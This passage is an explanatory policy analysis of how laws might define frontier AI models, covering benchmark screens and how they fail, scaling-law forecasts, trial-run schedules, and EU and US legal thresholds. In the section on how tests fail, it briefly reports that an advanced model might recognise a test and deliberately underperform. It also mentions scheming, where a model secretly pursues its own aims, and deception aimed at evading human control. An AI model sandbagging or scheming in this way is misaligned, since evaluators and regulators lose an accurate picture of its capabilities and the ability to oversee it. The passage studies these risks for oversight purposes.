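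If any one of several benchmarks can flag a model, false alarms also become more common. METR's template lists eight benchmarks. If each wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless models, and the errors were independent, together they would flag 1 − 0.98^8, or 15 percent. To keep the total at 10 percent, each could wrongly flag only about 1.3 percent. The true total would be lower because real errors overlap, since a strong general model tends to do well on every benchmark.

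The full evaluation can also miss dangerous models. If it detects 90 percent of those that reach it, it misses 0.95 of the 9.5, almost twice as many as the screen missed. Improving the full evaluation could then do more for safety than tightening the screen.

The result also depends on how many models are dangerous. If 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same screen would send 185 to full evaluation and miss 5 dangerous ones. Testing would cost about 70 percent more, but the screen would miss ten times as many dangerous models.

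### How the tests fail

Nobody knows the true catch rate of any such screen, and several problems could make it much lower than 95 percent.

When models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it stops distinguishing between them, which researchers call saturation. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), models had effectively solved GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 16 months after GPT-3.5's score in December 2022. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that a saturated test can be misleading. On the science test GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1.

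Saturation is a bigger problem for a relative threshold than for an absolute one. If every leading model scores above 90 percent on a test, the test cannot show which is best, but it can still show that a model scoring 60 percent has not reached a threshold of 80 percent.

Other benchmarks are faulty or give results that depend on who runs them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to. Questions can also leak into training data. Z.ai placed the programming ability of its model GLM-5.2 between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a new benchmark that CAISI had built and kept private. The wording of prompts matters too, as CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A regulator should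 therefore keep some of its questions secret and run each test in the same way for every model, while letting developers show that their model performs better with a different setup.

Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several performance gains that didn't require changing the model. A new method of combining many attempts at an answer let a 4-billion-parameter model match OpenAI's o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw.

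Because these methods spread after a model's release, Goemans and colleagues suspect that no developer can anticipate them all. They think testers should ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than try to find its absolute limit, which they consider increasingly hopeless. A law could specify those resources and that time. It could also give test results an expiry date, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests some companies might, and require a new test when better methods appear.

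Testers cannot access some data that could make a harmless model dangerous, such as classified data that a government may hold on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would, but they admit that nobody knows how much secret data would help.

Low scores can also be deliberate. If a high score brings new duties, a developer that runs its own tests benefits from a low one, and can get it simply by putting little effort into the testing. An advanced model might also recognise a test and underperform. The Frontier Model Forum did not yet consider this a significant risk when it wrote its report, but some of its members had begun to compare models' answers across tests and examine their reasoning. The Forum recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores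 as well as high ones. If an independent body tested the actual weights, the developer would have much less opportunity to lower the score, but the model could still underperform.

Narrow models are the hardest to detect because they can score very badly on general benchmarks. A DNA model such as Evo 2 was never trained to answer written questions, so METR's eight limits would not flag it, no matter how well it modeled viruses. If 2 of the 10 dangerous models in the worked example were of this kind, the screen would miss both, plus 5 percent of the other eight, or 2.4 in total. Running the same tests more carefully would not help. METR addresses this with a separate condition on chemical and biological data, which depends on what the developer knows about its training set rather than on a score.

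### The burden on start-ups

In *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in late 2024, the AI policy publication Transformer argues that replacing compute thresholds with direct tests would force every developer to pay for evaluations that only the largest companies could afford, so many start-ups would close. Most of the testing would also be wasted on models that foreseeably pose no risk. Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer would keep compute as the first filter.

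This is a good argument against giving every model a full evaluation, but a much weaker one against a cheap first test. The Frontier Model Forum says companies can complete comparisons based mostly on automated benchmarks within days. AISI's hardest published test, The Last Ones, is also affordable to run. One attempt, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Ten attempts, the number AISI averages over, would cost between $12 and $850. These prices exclude staff time and the cost of building the simulated network, but one institute can build the network once for everybody.

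Transformer also relied on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 suggest that this stopped being true in 2025. Transformer anticipated the problem and suggested either counting reinforcement learning too, or covering any model with similar capabilities to those above the threshold, which it called "a bit of a fudge". The second suggestion would require testing models below the threshold.

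Even with a cheap test, 99 harmless models a year would still face a full evaluation in the worked example, and a start-up might not survive a $1 million bill and a delayed launch. The regulator could carry out these evaluations at public expense, which would also prevent developers from choosing a lenient tester. This would cost $109 million a year, a substantial but not extraordinary amount for a public programme. The Forum estimates that a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, so the delay need not be long unless the results are worrying.

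Even an inexpensive test can only be run on a finished model, so Heim and Koessler rule out tests as a first filter. A regulator who wants to act before training ends would have to rely on forecasts.

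## Spotting risky training runs early

A forecast of what a model will be able to do must be based on measurements its developer can take before the full training run. Developers usually get these by training models with the same method but less compute. They already do this to choose their settings, so much of the information exists before a regulator asks for it. Officials outside the company see far less. They may learn who rented the chips or bought the data, or nothing at all until the public can download the model.

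### Small trial runs

To forecast a planned model's loss, a developer trains models of several smaller sizes, fits a curve to their losses and extends it to the planned size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them against models with up to 268 million. The predictions held over about an order of magnitude in model size. The smallest models trained in under an hour on one chip.

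Small models are easy to misjudge, though, because they are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of text moves the parameters. The researchers could not fit a reliable curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. They got a rough curve with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. A new method that does badly in a trial may just be poorly tuned, so a regulator who receives a reassuring forecast should ask how many combinations the developer tried.

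Small errors grow as the curve is extended further. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place a layer that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range. One design did better at the sizes they tested. When they extended the curves to larger sizes, the other design eventually overtook it if they let the lowest possible loss differ between the two, but never did if they assumed it was the same for both.

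The researchers also rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. A developer that uses a new algorithm with an old dataset can therefore learn a lot about a model's abilities from its loss alone. If the dataset changes, equal loss no longer implies equal abilities, and Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments are then of limited use for predicting large-scale results. This is a problem for regulators worried about small runs with unusual data.

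### Forecasting test scores

Several recent studies skip loss and predict test scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that scores on twelve popular benchmarks follow a simple formula, provided that the dataset and the ratio of tokens to parameters stay the same:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is training compute, and the researchers fit A and α separately for each benchmark.

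Suppose trial models score 20 percent at 10^22 FLOP and 40 percent at 10^23. The left side of the formula falls from 1.61 to 0.92, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.57. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 0.30, which is a score of 74 percent at 10^25. If the smallest model had scored 18 or 22 percent instead, the forecast would be 77 or 71 percent. This example extends the curve a hundredfold, but Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula on runs at most 6.7 times larger than the ones they fitted it to. They note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a programming test from models with a thousandth of the compute, although individual problems did not always follow the trend.

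*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a small neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict a new model's later scores from its scores and losses so far. The network learns how scores change during training from the records of publicly released models. This method suits a regulator who receives results while a run is in progress.

### Forecasts from existing models

A forecaster can also use models that other people have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed about 100 public models. They found that a single measure of general ability explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in standard benchmark results. Within a family, meaning models of different sizes built to the same recipe, ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

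S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into ability, and they differ between families. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a model to act over many steps.

A new algorithm or dataset starts a new model family with unknown constants. Ruan and colleagues consider even the three to five sizes in a typical open family too few for reliable predictions, so two trial models would be too few as well, although they are enough to draw a line. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) argues that most forecasting methods need either models trained at several scales or useful scores from many models, and someone assessing a new architecture or a single run has neither.

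*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models, using older models to predict how well the best newer ones would perform. Release date predicted performance better than compute did, probably because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. A regulator can use release date to estimate roughly what the leading models will do next year, but not to judge whether one particular run is unusual. The forecasts also depend on how much effort goes into using the model well. For one programming benchmark, the predicted score eleven months ahead was 54 percent with simple tools and 87 percent with the best publicly known ones.

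More elaborate statistical methods have not clearly helped. The method in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) was slightly less accurate than a simple baseline that used only a model's family and compute.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score that developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, which is closer to what a regulator would want to know. The estimate is a line that 98 percent of existing models fall below, so a better training recipe shows up as a cluster of models above it.

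These are the errors the studies report.

| Study | Basis of the prediction | What it predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Training compute | Scores of larger models on 12 benchmarks | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 on the worst benchmark |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Scores and losses so far | Later scores on 66 tasks | 2.0 points on average, against 3.6 for a standard formula |
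| Pimpale and colleagues | Release date or compute | Scores of the best newer models on 6 benchmarks | 8 to 20 points, depending on the method |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pre-training compute | The line that 98 percent of newer models fall below | Within 2 percentage points of 98 on four of six benchmarks |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since Pimpale and colleagues use an average that gives large errors extra weight. Still, they show fairly clearly that prediction works well for a somewhat larger model from the same family and much less well for new models from other companies. On the hardest mathematics test, newer models kept scoring above Zhang and colleagues' line.

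Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores has to be converted into an estimate of danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes doing this with data from human trials, like the threat simulations described earlier. Researchers would measure how uplift (the help a model gives) varied with older models' benchmark scores, then use that relationship to estimate a new model's uplift from its scores. They would run another human trial only as a spot check or if the estimate passed a set limit. The proposal is sensible for minor updates to a model, but the estimate could be too low if a developer had added hazardous data that raised uplift without raising scores on the chosen benchmarks.

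### Abilities that appear suddenly

Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance because those results were too noisy to fit. This improves the forecasts, but their method therefore cannot predict when a model scoring near chance will begin to succeed.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 percent). On others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or jumped abruptly after a long flat stretch. The pattern for a given task could also change with the experimental details. Results on a common-sense test were erratic in one study but followed a clean curve in another, though both had trained models on several of the same datasets. Developers therefore can't assume that a forecasting method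 that worked for one test will work for another.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Ruan and colleagues found that some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly follow a smooth curve when enough models are included. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a counterexample in which models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. It concludes that nobody can yet tell whether new methods will make such jumps predictable.

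One reason for sudden jumps is that a dangerous task may have many steps that must all succeed. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step attack, like the simulated one AISI uses, and has the same independent chance of completing each step.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

The skill at each step improves only gradually, while the whole attack goes from nearly impossible to more likely than not. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model may recover from a mistake, so the true curve would look different. But scoring the steps separately would still give much more warning than recording only whether the attack succeeded.

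Research on a model's internal workings might eventually give warning of other jumps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting when a model will develop induction heads during training. These are small internal mechanisms that continue patterns from earlier in the text. That ability is very narrow, and predicting it doesn't show that developers could predict when a model will be able to help with a weapon. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, describes evidence that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different training runs, though some runs differ substantially. If that holds for large models, a developer could use the history of one run to decide when to test the next.

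### Precursory capabilities

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests looking for the component skills themselves. A precursory capability is a smaller skill that a model needs to perform a particular dangerous action. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar risks, would arrange these skills in zones, from basic abilities to those society most wants to avoid. In the hacking example, finding a weakness in a program might be in an early zone, and turning it into a working attack in a later one.

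Developers would tell a government AI institute as soon as they found such a skill, before releasing the model. The institutes would warn one another and protect the more sensitive reports, classifying them if necessary. Companies could also use the zones in their own safety policies, so that each new skill triggered a specific precaution.

This would be a good basis for early tests, because a small trial model may already have some component skills even when it cannot complete the whole task. But it is hard to know which skills are necessary. A model that lacks one may get it from a tool or a human partner, and a new method of attack may not need it. Apollo Research illustrates its zones with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but says the example is not exhaustive. It proposes that the Frontier Model Forum start building agreement among developers and that standards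 bodies take over later.

### A schedule for a run of 10^25 FLOP

Forecasts are most useful if the developer has to compare them with results before it uses more compute. *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposed that a developer with a better algorithm or dataset should start with far less compute than the leading models used, then pause to test how capable the model already is. Tests would become more frequent as compute increased, and training would stop automatically if scores jumped or early results suggested that the model would far surpass existing ones.

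A small trial model will rarely beat the leading model outright, so it is better to compare it with older models that used the same amount of compute. The schedule below applies this comparison to a planned run of 10^25 FLOP. It assumes 20 training tokens per parameter and H100 chips that rent for $3 an hour and run at half their peak speed.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Share of planned compute | Cost |
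|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial at 10^22 FLOP | 9 billion | 180 billion | 0.1% | $17,000 |
| Trial at 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 580 billion | 1% | $170,000 |
| Trial at 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 10% | $1.7 million |
| Full run at 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 100% | $17 million |

The trials add about 11 percent to the run's compute, nearly all of it for the largest trial. The developer could skip that trial and instead test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the full-size model partway through training. But after 10^24 FLOP, the full-size model would have been trained on only 2 tokens per parameter, so it would probably do worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. A checkpoint might be acceptable if the two smaller trials showed nothing unusual.

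At each stage, the developer calculates its advantage in the same way as for a new dataset, from the compute that older models needed to reach the same score. Suppose the new method is 2 times ahead at 10^22 FLOP and 3 times ahead at 10^23. The advantage has grown by half, so the developer should expect it to be about 4.5 times at 10^24 and 6.75 times at 10^25. The finished model, trained with 10^25 FLOP, would then have an effective compute of 6.75 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming a constant advantage after the first trial would have given a prediction of only 2 × 10^25. An advantage can also shrink as models grow, and the same assumption would then give an overestimate.

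Zhang and colleagues provide a reference line for the trial at 10^24. At that compute, the line is at 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 42 percent on the science test GPQA. A trial model that scored 70 percent on MMLU-Pro would be far above the line. The line describes models after post-training, so the developer should fine-tune the trial model before comparing it. Without fine-tuning, models fall well short of the line on mathematics and following instructions, but not on factual knowledge.

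A fourfold advantage would be a reasonable threshold for escalating. Good public datasets already differ by a factor of two or three, so a lower limit would flag many ordinary improvements. In the example, the developer could see after the second trial that the third would probably pass the limit. Once it did, the developer would run full tests for dangerous capabilities on the 10^24 model, notify the regulator and protect the weights against theft before starting the full run. It would also test the full-size model more often. After 10^24, it could test at every 40 percent increase in compute rather than at every doubling, which would raise the number of tests before the end from three to six.

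A developer that has added specialist data in a hazardous field should also test the model in that field at every stage, including for precursors to dangerous capabilities, whatever the general comparison shows. None of these trials includes the reasoning training that may follow, so the developer has to test again after that training.

Large companies already do parts of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects their commitments on when to test:

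- Microsoft checks for leading indicators of dangerous abilities during pre-training, after it and before release.
- Anthropic's policy at the time, which it has since replaced, called for fuller testing of a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one fully tested.
- The Korean company Naver tests every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.
- Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice run light tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, compute or stage of development.

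Other commitments are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that Meta's framework does not specify how often to test models, either by effective compute or by time.

The same schedule would work for a smaller run, with trials at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute. For a run of 10^23 FLOP, these would cost about $19,000 in total, but the smallest models might do no better than guessing on most tests. The full run would also take less than five days on 512 chips, so a developer of that size may find it simpler to finish the model, keep it private and test it before release. Early trials are more valuable when a run lasts months and thieves or employees might take the model before it is finished.

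### What outsiders can see

All of this depends on the developer's cooperation. A regulator needs other sources of information to find unreported runs, and small runs are harder to detect than large ones.

| Source | What it could reveal about a small run | Privacy and burden | In operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by compute providers | Who used the chips, when and how many | Exposes customers' identity and usage, and needs many reports if the limit is low | Providers have the billing records, but the frontier AI laws in the EU and American states put their duties on developers |
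| Workload records | The code and dataset behind each run | Exposes trade secrets and requires an auditor | Only a proposal |
| Reports by data vendors | The purchase of a specialist collection before training | Exposes buyers' research plans, and vendors must check identities | Mostly a proposal |
| Monitoring of API use | Heavy use of a strong model as a teacher | Companies must examine their customers' traffic | Some companies look for it on their own initiative |
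| Tests of new open-weight models | What the model can do, after release | No private information, but the public pays for the tests | Yes, mainly for leading models |
| Whistleblowers | Plans, data and ignored warnings | Employees risk their careers, and trade secrets may leak | Some companies and laws provide for it |

Compute providers are the obvious place to start, because they already bill customers for the hours they use. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 55,000 chip-hours. If providers had to report every customer who used that much, they would report many businesses and laboratories doing ordinary work, and the reports would contain nothing about data or algorithms. Hillebrandt would go further and have cloud servers run software that warns customers when their models are improving unusually fast. That would reveal more about small runs, but providers would need to see the results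 of customers' experiments, and many customers would reasonably refuse to share them.

Workload records contain the missing details. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their chips. For research jobs, the log would show the owner, hours used, code and datasets. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. The purpose is to check how much compute goes to making AI more capable, as in the pacing proposals described earlier.

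The published summary would not reveal a small run. A company with 500,000 chips has 168 million chip-hours in two weeks, and a run of 10^23 FLOP would use 0.03 percent of them. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error in the totals to about 6 percent, which is 180 times the size of the run. The run would appear only in the underlying log, where an inspector could search for jobs that used a particular dataset. The log would also contain customers' conversations with the company's models, except where the company has agreed not to keep them, so a regulator should have access only to the research entries. A start-up not covered by any pacing rule would presumably keep no such log.

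Hausenloy and colleagues propose that data vendors check and report their customers, which could reveal a project that needs very little compute. Some scientific databases already register their users, including GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus data. Limiting the requirement to hazardous fields would keep the burden small and exempt the many buyers of ordinary text. But a purchase shows only that someone has the data, and most buyers of biological data are doing legitimate research.

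The company that runs a strong model is in the best position to notice large-scale distillation through its API, the online service that lets customers' software query the model. The student in the earlier example learned from 500 billion tokens of a teacher's text, which would cost $5 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. A hobbyist who fine-tunes on a thousand short answers would spend about $5 and look like any other customer. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but gave few details. Even a very large order shows only that a customer bought a lot of text, which might equally be for translating documents or writing software. A company may also be too quick to accuse a competitor.

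Testing newly released open-weight models avoids most of these privacy problems. It comes too late to prevent a release, but it can catch a small, unreported training run, whatever made the model capable. Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 open-weight models from April 2024 to March 2026, so a public body could also do it on a large scale. They also found that a well-chosen sample could recover nearly the same line for about a fifth of the testing cost. A regulator could run cheap tests on every notable release and fuller ones on any model that scored far above others trained with the same compute. Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks measure general ability, so the regulator would have to add tests for hazardous fields.

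Whistleblowers may be the only outside source for a private run on data the developer already had. They can report what the developer intended and whether it ignored a worrying test, which logs of chip-hours would not show. METR quotes Anthropic's commitment to let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. California's act protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but it defines frontier developers by training compute, so employees of developers that use less compute are not covered. Those employees might also have no violation to report, since the law would not have required their company to test the model or tell anyone about it. If the law required even a short data declaration, they could report a false answer as a violation.

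## Combining the measures in a legal definition

A data declaration, a trial run or a test score affects whether a model is in scope only if the law gives it that effect. In California, New York and Illinois, none of them has that effect, and a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. EU law also starts with a compute threshold, but a developer can argue that a model above it should be out of scope, and officials can include a model below it.

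### The EU's presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks and other technical tools are supposed to establish whether a model has them, but the Act presumes, without requiring a test first, that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does.

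The presumption is now much broader than the definition. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. The model is no longer among the most advanced, but the Act still presumes that it matches them.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the notice may therefore be due before training ends. For example, a developer that has booked the chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP already knows the model will pass the threshold.

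With the notice, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the category, but the provider bears the burden of proof. If the European Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so the provider gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

A provider can argue that its model trails the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The first argument gets easier to make every year, even though the model becomes no safer. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was a leading model in 2023, but two and a half years later it scored 24 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. The Commission has some grounds to refuse such an argument, because Article 52 allows the exception only "exceptionally", for a model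 whose specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk.

### Designation below the threshold

The European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) counts seven of these criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission's preliminary view is that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

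The annex is therefore one of the few legal texts that mention data quality. But its only example of a measure is the number of tokens, which measures the amount of data, not its quality. To apply the criterion, officials would have to find their own method, such as the small-model comparison described earlier.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 experts. An alert needs at least a simple majority, according to the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it gives new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

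This procedure has two gaps. First, a designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so the European Commission could struggle to designate a dangerous model that is a year behind them. Second, the model must be general-purpose, and the Commission treats the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as the usual sign of this. A DNA model can do none of these, so it would have to show unusual generality to qualify.

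The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold by October 2026. Until recently it had limited means of enforcing its decisions. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

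Later that month, the Commission sent information requests about safety and security to companies, including some Chinese ones. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that officials were reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, and that the requests did not imply any breach. Officials could learn of new models from the replies, but only from companies they already had reason to ask.

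The Commission does not seem to be prioritising the criteria for designation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note from February that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and work on the systemic-risk criteria as something to leave aside. It was unclear whether that meant no new criteria in 2026. If the review raises the threshold, the presumption will cover fewer models and the Commission will have to rely more on designation, so it would make sense to revise the threshold and the criteria together.

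### The American definitions

President Biden's 2023 order contained two definitions, which Bullock and colleagues quote in full. The broader one required a model to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and have a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

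No developer could calculate whether its model "could be easily modified" in this way. The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it did, the two compute thresholds described earlier applied, one general and one for biological models.

The two definitions did not match. The interim test would cover some biological models that the broad definition seems to leave out, because many have far fewer than ten billion parameters and a DNA model is arguably not trained on broad data. Conversely, the broad definition could cover a distilled model of 20 billion parameters that the interim test would miss, because the model might be able to do every task on the order's list while using far too little compute to meet the test.

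The American laws that followed kept the compute test but dropped the description of dangerous tasks from the definition of a frontier model. The Center for Data Innovation compared them in August 2026 and found that New York, Illinois and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, all use California's definition.

| Rule | What puts a model in scope | A dangerous model below the figure | Status in October 2026 |
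|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The Commission may designate it | In force, with fines possible since August |
| US order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequences | Out of scope unless Commerce changed the conditions | No longer in force |
| California, SB 53 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | Out of scope | In force since January |
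| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | Out of scope | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Out of scope | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | As in California | Out of scope | A discussion draft in August |

South Korea's rules use the same figure. The shared figure makes compliance easier, but it doesn't mean that these governments have independent evidence for it. The Center sees no strong technical basis for the figure.

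The 10^26 FLOP threshold had a purpose in 2023. Bullock and colleagues explain that the most capable models then had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a run of 10^26 would be a significant step into unknown territory. A run of that size no longer is, since the first model passed that level in early 2025. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP today may well be weaker than models that developers and regulators have studied for a year.

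### Joining criteria with "and" or "or"

A legal definition with two tests can require a model to meet both or at least one. California's legislators tried each approach in 2024 while drafting SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

The May 2024 version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with fewer, if the number was large enough that the model could "reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Bullock and colleagues describe this second criterion as an attempt to keep the bill from becoming outdated, because it would still cover capable models as algorithms improved.

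The alternative was in effect a threshold adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, but it gave no formula for the adjustment. A developer in May 2026 would have had to work out how much compute then matched 10^26 in 2024, which is 1.1 × 10^25 if the yearly gain is threefold, 2.8 × 10^24 if it is sixfold, and 3.9 × 10^23 if it is sixteenfold. The wording also tied expected performance to the amount of compute, so a company could argue that it didn't cover a small model whose ability came from a strong teacher model. Because the comparison used general benchmarks, it would also have missed a model that was dangerous only in biology.

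The final version required a run to exceed 10^26 operations and to cost more than $100 million. The cost requirement changed little at first, because a run of that size already cost more than $100 million. At the price assumed earlier, $3 an hour for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed, it costs about $170 million. If the price fell to $1.75 an hour, the same run would cost $98 million and fall outside the definition, although the model would be just as capable.

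Suppose a regulator has a compute test and a capability test, and there are 10 dangerous models and 990 harmless ones. The figures for each test are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

| Test | Dangerous models in scope | Harmless models in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 6 | 100 |
| Capability alone | 8 | 50 |
| Compute and capability | 4.8 | 5 |
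| Compute or capability | 9.2 | 145 |

A rule that joins its tests with "and" exempts almost every harmless model, but also more than half of the dangerous ones. A rule that joins them with "or" misses fewer than one dangerous model but covers 145 harmless ones. That tradeoff is acceptable if developers only have to send the regulator a short form, but poor if the duty costs each of them millions of dollars. A law can use both, requiring reports on models that meet any test and reserving the most expensive duties for developers of models that meet every test. But if compute is one of the tests that must all be met, the developer of a model below the compute threshold will never have those duties, however dangerous the model is.

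### Fixed figures or delegated updates

A legislature can write the figure into the statute or let an agency set it. According to Bullock and colleagues, an agency has more technical expertise and can act more quickly, while a statute has greater democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court.

American export controls on supercomputers show how a fixed technical measure becomes outdated. In the 1990s, the rules defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became useless, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A regulator that could change only the threshold could not have fixed this problem.

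Updates can still be slow when a legislature delegates them to an agency. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed change, invite comments, respond to them, and then wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. Bullock and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes several months to several years, and a White House review can add several more months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a threshold that was right at the start of an 18-month process will be about five times too high by the end. If they become six times as efficient each year, it will be about fifteen times too high.

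Congress could shorten the process by setting a deadline or waiving the comment period. Agencies can also skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it restricted chip sales to China without the usual 30-day wait. A statute could also set the method of calculation, so the agency would only have to publish a new efficiency estimate. That would be quicker, but the definition would then depend heavily on an estimate that researchers still dispute.

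Recent court decisions also limit how much American agencies can do with a vague statute. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Bullock and colleagues illustrate the change with an energy-efficiency law that defined "small electric motor" imprecisely. When the Energy Department interpreted the term in 2010 to include motors of up to 3 horsepower, manufacturers sued, and a court deferred to the department. Today, the court would decide for itself which reading was better.

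A federal law that covered models "similar" to those trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, but did not say who should work out the equivalent, would invite the same dispute. Congress can avoid it by explicitly authorising an agency to define the term and update it. The authorisation also needs to cover more than compute thresholds. Bullock and colleagues warn that an agency with power only to update those thresholds might be unable to consider other factors when responding to a technical breakthrough.

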